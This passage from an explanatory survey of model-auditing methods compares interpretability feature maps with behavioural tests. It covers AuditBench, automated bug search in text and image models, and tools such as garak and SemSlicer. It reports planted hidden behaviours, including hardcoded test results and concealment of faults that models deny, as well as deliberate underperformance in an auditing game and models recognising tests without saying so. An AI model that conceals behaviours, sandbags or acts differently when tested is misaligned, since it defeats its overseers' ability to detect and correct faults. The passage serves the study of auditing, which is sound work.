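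The feature table in this test was small. The researchers ran each model on 50 general prompts, listed the 50 most active features at every token, and had a language model remove features about syntax, along with any positions where the features had no common theme. A behaviour that appears only when a user mentions particular legislation might not show up in features recorded on such prompts. The dictionary also came from the original Llama, and the agent could not compare a model's features with those of the original. AuditBench is therefore good evidence against giving an agent a short list of active features, but weaker evidence against comparing a model before and after training.

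The features did help with one of the models that expressed scepticism about regulating AI, the version trained on documents with the milder concealment. With chat alone, the agent discovered the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs. With the feature table, which included features for AI governance and criticism of governments, it asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 of 16. But two of the output-only tools led to success in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

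None of the internal tools helped with the models that favoured Anthropic researchers. When the agent had these models write the user's messages, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the models treated people from different companies, and it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

### Why useful evidence did not always help

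Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce relevant evidence without making the agent more successful. For the model that hardcoded test results, the table included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This is close to the hidden behaviour, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed it. The feature's relevance is easy to see for someone who already knows the answer, but the agent had to pick it out from many others and form a specific suspicion from it.

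Agents made the same mistake with behavioural evidence. Petri's summaries of one model described it growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but the agents interpreted this as flattery.

Some tools also distracted the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and often used those questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. They detected a model's tendency to defer to users who were wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but their success on a model with strong views about animal welfare fell from 60 runs to 37. Another tool pushed the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty. The model then often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent's overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

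In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion without prepared inputs, the agent never used it, though it could have helped. A stronger agent might make better use of both feature tables and behavioural tools, so these success rates partly reflect Claude Haiku 4.5's ability as an agent.

The scoring leaves out false alarms. A run with nine wrong guesses and one correct guess counts as a success, and every model had a planted behaviour. The results therefore don't show how often the agent would report a fault in a sound model, or how much work a developer would waste on wrong guesses.

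Agents' success depended heavily on how the researchers planted a behaviour. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that measures of a planted-fault model's realism correlate with its audit results, but does not show that one causes the other. Nobody knows which type of planted fault best resembles the faults of a future model.

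### Faults that nobody planted

AuditBench also contained an accidental fault, which Sheshadri and colleagues found and traced to its cause without a map. They had a language model read 11,060 audit transcripts and look for odd behaviour other than the planted kind. This turned up models that wrote the user's reply after finishing their own answer. A follow-up check found this in 20.3% of the sampled transcripts, almost all from models with the stronger concealment training. The cause was in the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

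Kempf and colleagues also used their two methods, one with a dictionary and one without, to look for unplanned differences between two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both methods found that the newer release used more tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers containing them rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The method without a dictionary described the change as more tables, whereas the dictionary method reported more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters used to draw tables. A person can work out the connection here, but low-level descriptions of a less familiar change could be hard to interpret.

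*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) also studies natural faults. Its system collects 30 answers to each of several thousand prompts, most of them written by real users, and has a language model flag unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt, collects new answers and measures whether the behaviour becomes more or less common.

For example, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, usually as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. Gemma had relied on the names instead of the arithmetic. Using only Gemma's outputs, the system found a misleading cue that nobody had specified and showed that it affected the answers.

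Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether internal tools could help explain such behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. In some tests it could also look up the active features at up to 32 tokens per request. Across 1,294 of these questions about Gemma, access to the features changed the AUC by no more than 0.005. Two other tools, which describe activations in words, did not help either.

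The researchers say the same kinds of tool had worked on planted faults because narrow training often introduces a concept that has no place in the conversation, such as a secret word, and an auditor can look for features that don't belong. A natural fault usually depends on something already in the prompt. In Gemma's case, features for the names `max` and `min` would be expected whether or not they caused the mistake. A list of active features rarely shows that one of them led to the answer.

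The tools read one conversation at a time and the auditor already knew about the odd behaviour, so this was not a test of population-level maps. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that scanning many conversations for something unusual is a different use. Their system also ignores behaviour that occurs in fewer than 30% of answers to a prompt.

They also questioned the argument that internal tools are valuable for suggesting hypotheses. They took four published cases in which such a tool had suggested the cause of an odd behaviour, and described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two language models that predated the publication. For every case, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Once somebody has noticed a strange behaviour, a good guess about its cause may not require activations. A map would be more useful if it drew attention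 to behaviour nobody had noticed.

### Competency Gaps against garak and AutoDetect

Bohacek and colleagues compared Competency Gaps with two behavioural tools, garak and AutoDetect. Competency Gaps uses a feature dictionary to break down benchmark results by concept. Garak sends a model prompts designed to expose security and safety weaknesses. In AutoDetect, one language model divides a task into skills, a second writes questions and adapts them to the tested model's mistakes, and a third marks the answers.

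The tools divide a model's abilities differently, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro match each behavioural category to a set of dictionary concepts. They used 11 of garak's 33 categories. Competency Gaps does not analyse attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, so the map leaves out a large class of faults that garak tests.

Competency Gaps identified all three of the weaknesses that garak found in Llama 3.1 8B, all nine that it found in Gemma 2 2B, and 42 of the 43 that AutoDetect found in Llama. It also reported weaknesses in categories where the behavioural tools had found none: six of garak's categories for Llama and two for Gemma, and 73 of AutoDetect's for Llama.

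These extra findings undermine the agreement. AutoDetect has 116 categories, and Competency Gaps reported a weakness in 42 + 73 = 115 of them. A method that flagged any 115 categories at random would always include at least 42 of AutoDetect's 43. For Gemma, it flagged all 11 of the garak categories, so it could not have missed any. For Llama, it flagged 9 of the 11, and a random choice of nine would include all three of garak's weaknesses about half the time:

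$$\binom{8}{6}\bigg/\binom{11}{9} = \frac{28}{55} \approx 0.51$$

The matching probably contributed to this, because a category could count as a weakness even if only some of its matched concepts had low scores. With several concepts matched to each category and thousands of low-scoring concepts in the dictionary, most categories will include at least one.

The 73 additional categories might still contain real weaknesses that AutoDetect missed. They include scientific notation, mathematical limits and absolute values, which are easy to check with new questions. Until someone does this, the comparison shows that Competency Gaps produces a much longer list, but not whether that list is more accurate.

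### Searching for failures in images

Gao and colleagues tested Domino's captions and AdaVision's descriptions in the same way, on newly gathered pictures. Each method supplied five descriptions for each of the six ImageNet categories.

The stronger classifier, ViT-H/14, failed on 28.5% of the pictures matching AdaVision's descriptions and 7% to 9% of those matching Domino's captions. The weaker ResNet-50 failed on 56.9% and 20% to 25%, respectively. The AdaVision users had searched only for failures of ViT-H/14, but ResNet-50 also failed on many of the pictures matching their descriptions, so many of these pictures were probably difficult for classifiers in general.

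Domino had far fewer pictures to draw on than AdaVision. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per category, and ViT-H/14 failed on about 11% of those in the six categories, so Domino had to form five groups from around six errors per category. AdaVision could search billions of pictures, and the researchers kept the five descriptions with the most failures. They measured the final rates on pictures the users had not seen, but these came from the same web collection as the search. The comparison shows the advantage of gathering new data more than a weakness of clustering.

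AdaVision also helped people who had not built it. In a study with 40 participants, 12 found at least two separate bugs with AdaVision in a session of 15 to 20 minutes. Only one did so with a version that searched by description alone and offered no suggestions. Participants discovered two spurious correlations in ViT-H/14, which tended to predict "microwave" for images of a kitchen worktop and "cauldron" for images of a witch's hat. Google's commercial object detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow.

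Gao and colleagues then trained ViT-H/14 on 20 pictures from each of the 30 AdaVision groups. Its accuracy on new pictures from those groups rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, while training on the same number of ordinary pictures of the same objects raised it to 82.5%. Targeted data could therefore reduce the weaknesses identified in the descriptions without lowering overall accuracy on ImageNet, which stayed at 88.4%.

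*Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for failures in image generators. Its atlas is a tree of prompts rather than a map of activations. The tree combines 758 objects with 437 attributes, starting with prompts such as "dog" and adding up to two attributes. For each prompt, the generator makes 25 images and another model checks them with multiple-choice questions. If fewer than 80% of the answers match the prompt, the prompt counts as a failure and the search skips its longer versions. A small network, trained during the search, predicts which prompts are likely to fail so the search can try those first.

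The search found 247,430 failing prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5, out of 439,467 tried. The failures ranged from basic ones, such as badminton rackets, to combinations, such as a sitting zebra. Chen and colleagues argue that clustering a fixed test set can't match this coverage or isolate the word responsible for a failure, but they did not run a clustering method for comparison.

Nobody can investigate a quarter of a million failures one by one, and some may be mistakes by the checking model. Its judgements matched people's on 96% of objects but only about 85% of attributes, so with a threshold of 80% it could reject some prompts that the generator handled well. The search also needs a list of concepts, as a feature dictionary does. It can't find failures that involve two objects, or objects missing from the list. It required about 11 million images for one generator.

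### From a suspected group to a measured error rate

Maps and behavioural tests can divide the work. A map suggests that some group of inputs belongs together, someone describes the group, and new examples that fit the description show how often the model fails. The noodles on the activation atlas became evidence of a fault only after the researchers pasted noodles into photographs of frying pans. Gao and colleagues define a bug in these terms. If $t$ is a description and $x$ an input, the failure rate among inputs that fit the description must be much higher than the overall rate:

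$$P(\text{fail} \mid x \text{ fits } t) \gg P(\text{fail})$$

The examples can be hard to gather. Suppose a developer suspects that a classifier wrongly labels comments about Muslims as toxic. Searching for "Muslim" or "Islam" misses indirect references, such as a complaint about immigrants with ties to Saudi Arabia. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* presents SemSlicer, a tool that uses language models to find these comments. A strong model helps write the instructions and label a few examples, then a cheaper model applies the instructions to the whole dataset. Selecting a group from 6,000 comments cost between $0.26 and $9.56, compared with an estimated $432 for human workers.

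The selection does not have to be perfect. If a share $\pi$ of the selected examples really belong to the group, and the rest are typical of the remaining data, the measured error rate is roughly

$$\pi\, e_{\text{group}} + (1-\pi)\, e_{\text{rest}}$$

If a model's error rate is 25% on a group and 6% elsewhere, a selection in which half the examples come from outside the group will have an error rate of about 15.5%, which understates the problem but is still well above 6%. In tests on 26 groups from four datasets, SemSlicer identified all seven groups on which a model did significantly worse, with one false alarm. The quality of its selections varied between datasets. When it selected comments about women, none of its nine configurations scored above 43% on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, on a set of real online comments, but all nine scored at least 89% on a set of artificial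 test comments. The researchers supplied the 26 group names, so the experiment tested only whether SemSlicer could confirm suspected weaknesses.

Another way to combine the approaches is to have a person label a few well-chosen errors. In Zhang, Wald and colleagues' *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), an algorithm starts with a few comments labelled as inside or outside a group. It represents each comment by activations from Llama 3.1 8B or by sparse autoencoder features, then repeatedly selects the comments it classifies with the least confidence for a person to label.

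For groups such as comments about women or Christians, a few hundred labels were enough for high accuracy. Groups defined by readers' reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad", were much harder, and accuracy on some barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. Comments that provoke disagreement have few words in common. On the "disagree" group, a simple classifier reached 83.0% accuracy with autoencoder features and 81.0% with ordinary activations. A small neural network using ordinary activations did best, reaching 85.8% with only 250 labels. The researchers do not report what share of comments belong to the group, so it is unclear how much better these results are than always answering "no". The method also needs initial examples of the group, which could come from a cluster on a map.

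| Approach | What it needs | What it can find | What it can prove | What it typically misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test suite | Inputs with known right answers | Expected faults, and old faults that return after an update | The error rate on the tested inputs | Anything the testers did not think of |
| Guided search | A large pool of inputs or a way to generate them, and a judge | New kinds of input that cause errors | The error rate on new inputs that fit a description | Inputs missing from the pool or hard to describe |
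| Auditing agent | The ability to question the model | Habits in conversation, including some the model denies | That the model behaves this way in particular conversations | Rare triggers, and behaviour that changes during tests |
| Own-model map | Activations for many inputs | Cues and groups that the model represents | That the model represents a cue, but not that it uses it | Rare or weakly represented features |
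| External-embedding map | Many inputs, plus the model's errors to find failing groups | Unlabelled groups and gaps between datasets | Little about the model until someone tests new examples | Differences that the other model does not represent |

### Whether behavioural tests are enough

A developer could reasonably decide to skip the map. Any suspicion it raises must be confirmed with a behavioural test, and in the comparisons so far, searching through outputs has usually worked at least as well. Testers are also less limited than they were to finding what they already suspect. Karvonen and colleagues' system flagged the `randomNum` error although nobody had proposed it, and AuditBench's best tools generated their own inputs. These methods can also work on models whose developers don't share activations, although some need special access.

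Behavioural tests are least convincing when a model behaves differently in tests and in use. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which access to outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Anthropic's models have recognised tests without saying so, and more conversations of the same kind would not have revealed this. A fault can also be present before it affects any tested answer. In OpenAI's experiments, the "toxic persona" feature was more active even in a retrained GPT-4o that still passed the misalignment test.

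These examples give a reason to look inside a model, but a map may not solve the problem. OpenAI's researchers already knew which feature to watch. In AuditBench, the internal tools were least useful on the models trained most strongly not to confess, where an auditor would most want an alternative to asking questions.

For ordinary errors, such as a detector that misses snowy stop signs, a developer with limited time should probably start with a guided search, because it both finds new failures and measures the error rate. A map becomes more attractive when the developer has a large unlabelled dataset to sort, an earlier version of the model to compare, or a specific reason to distrust the model's behaviour in tests.
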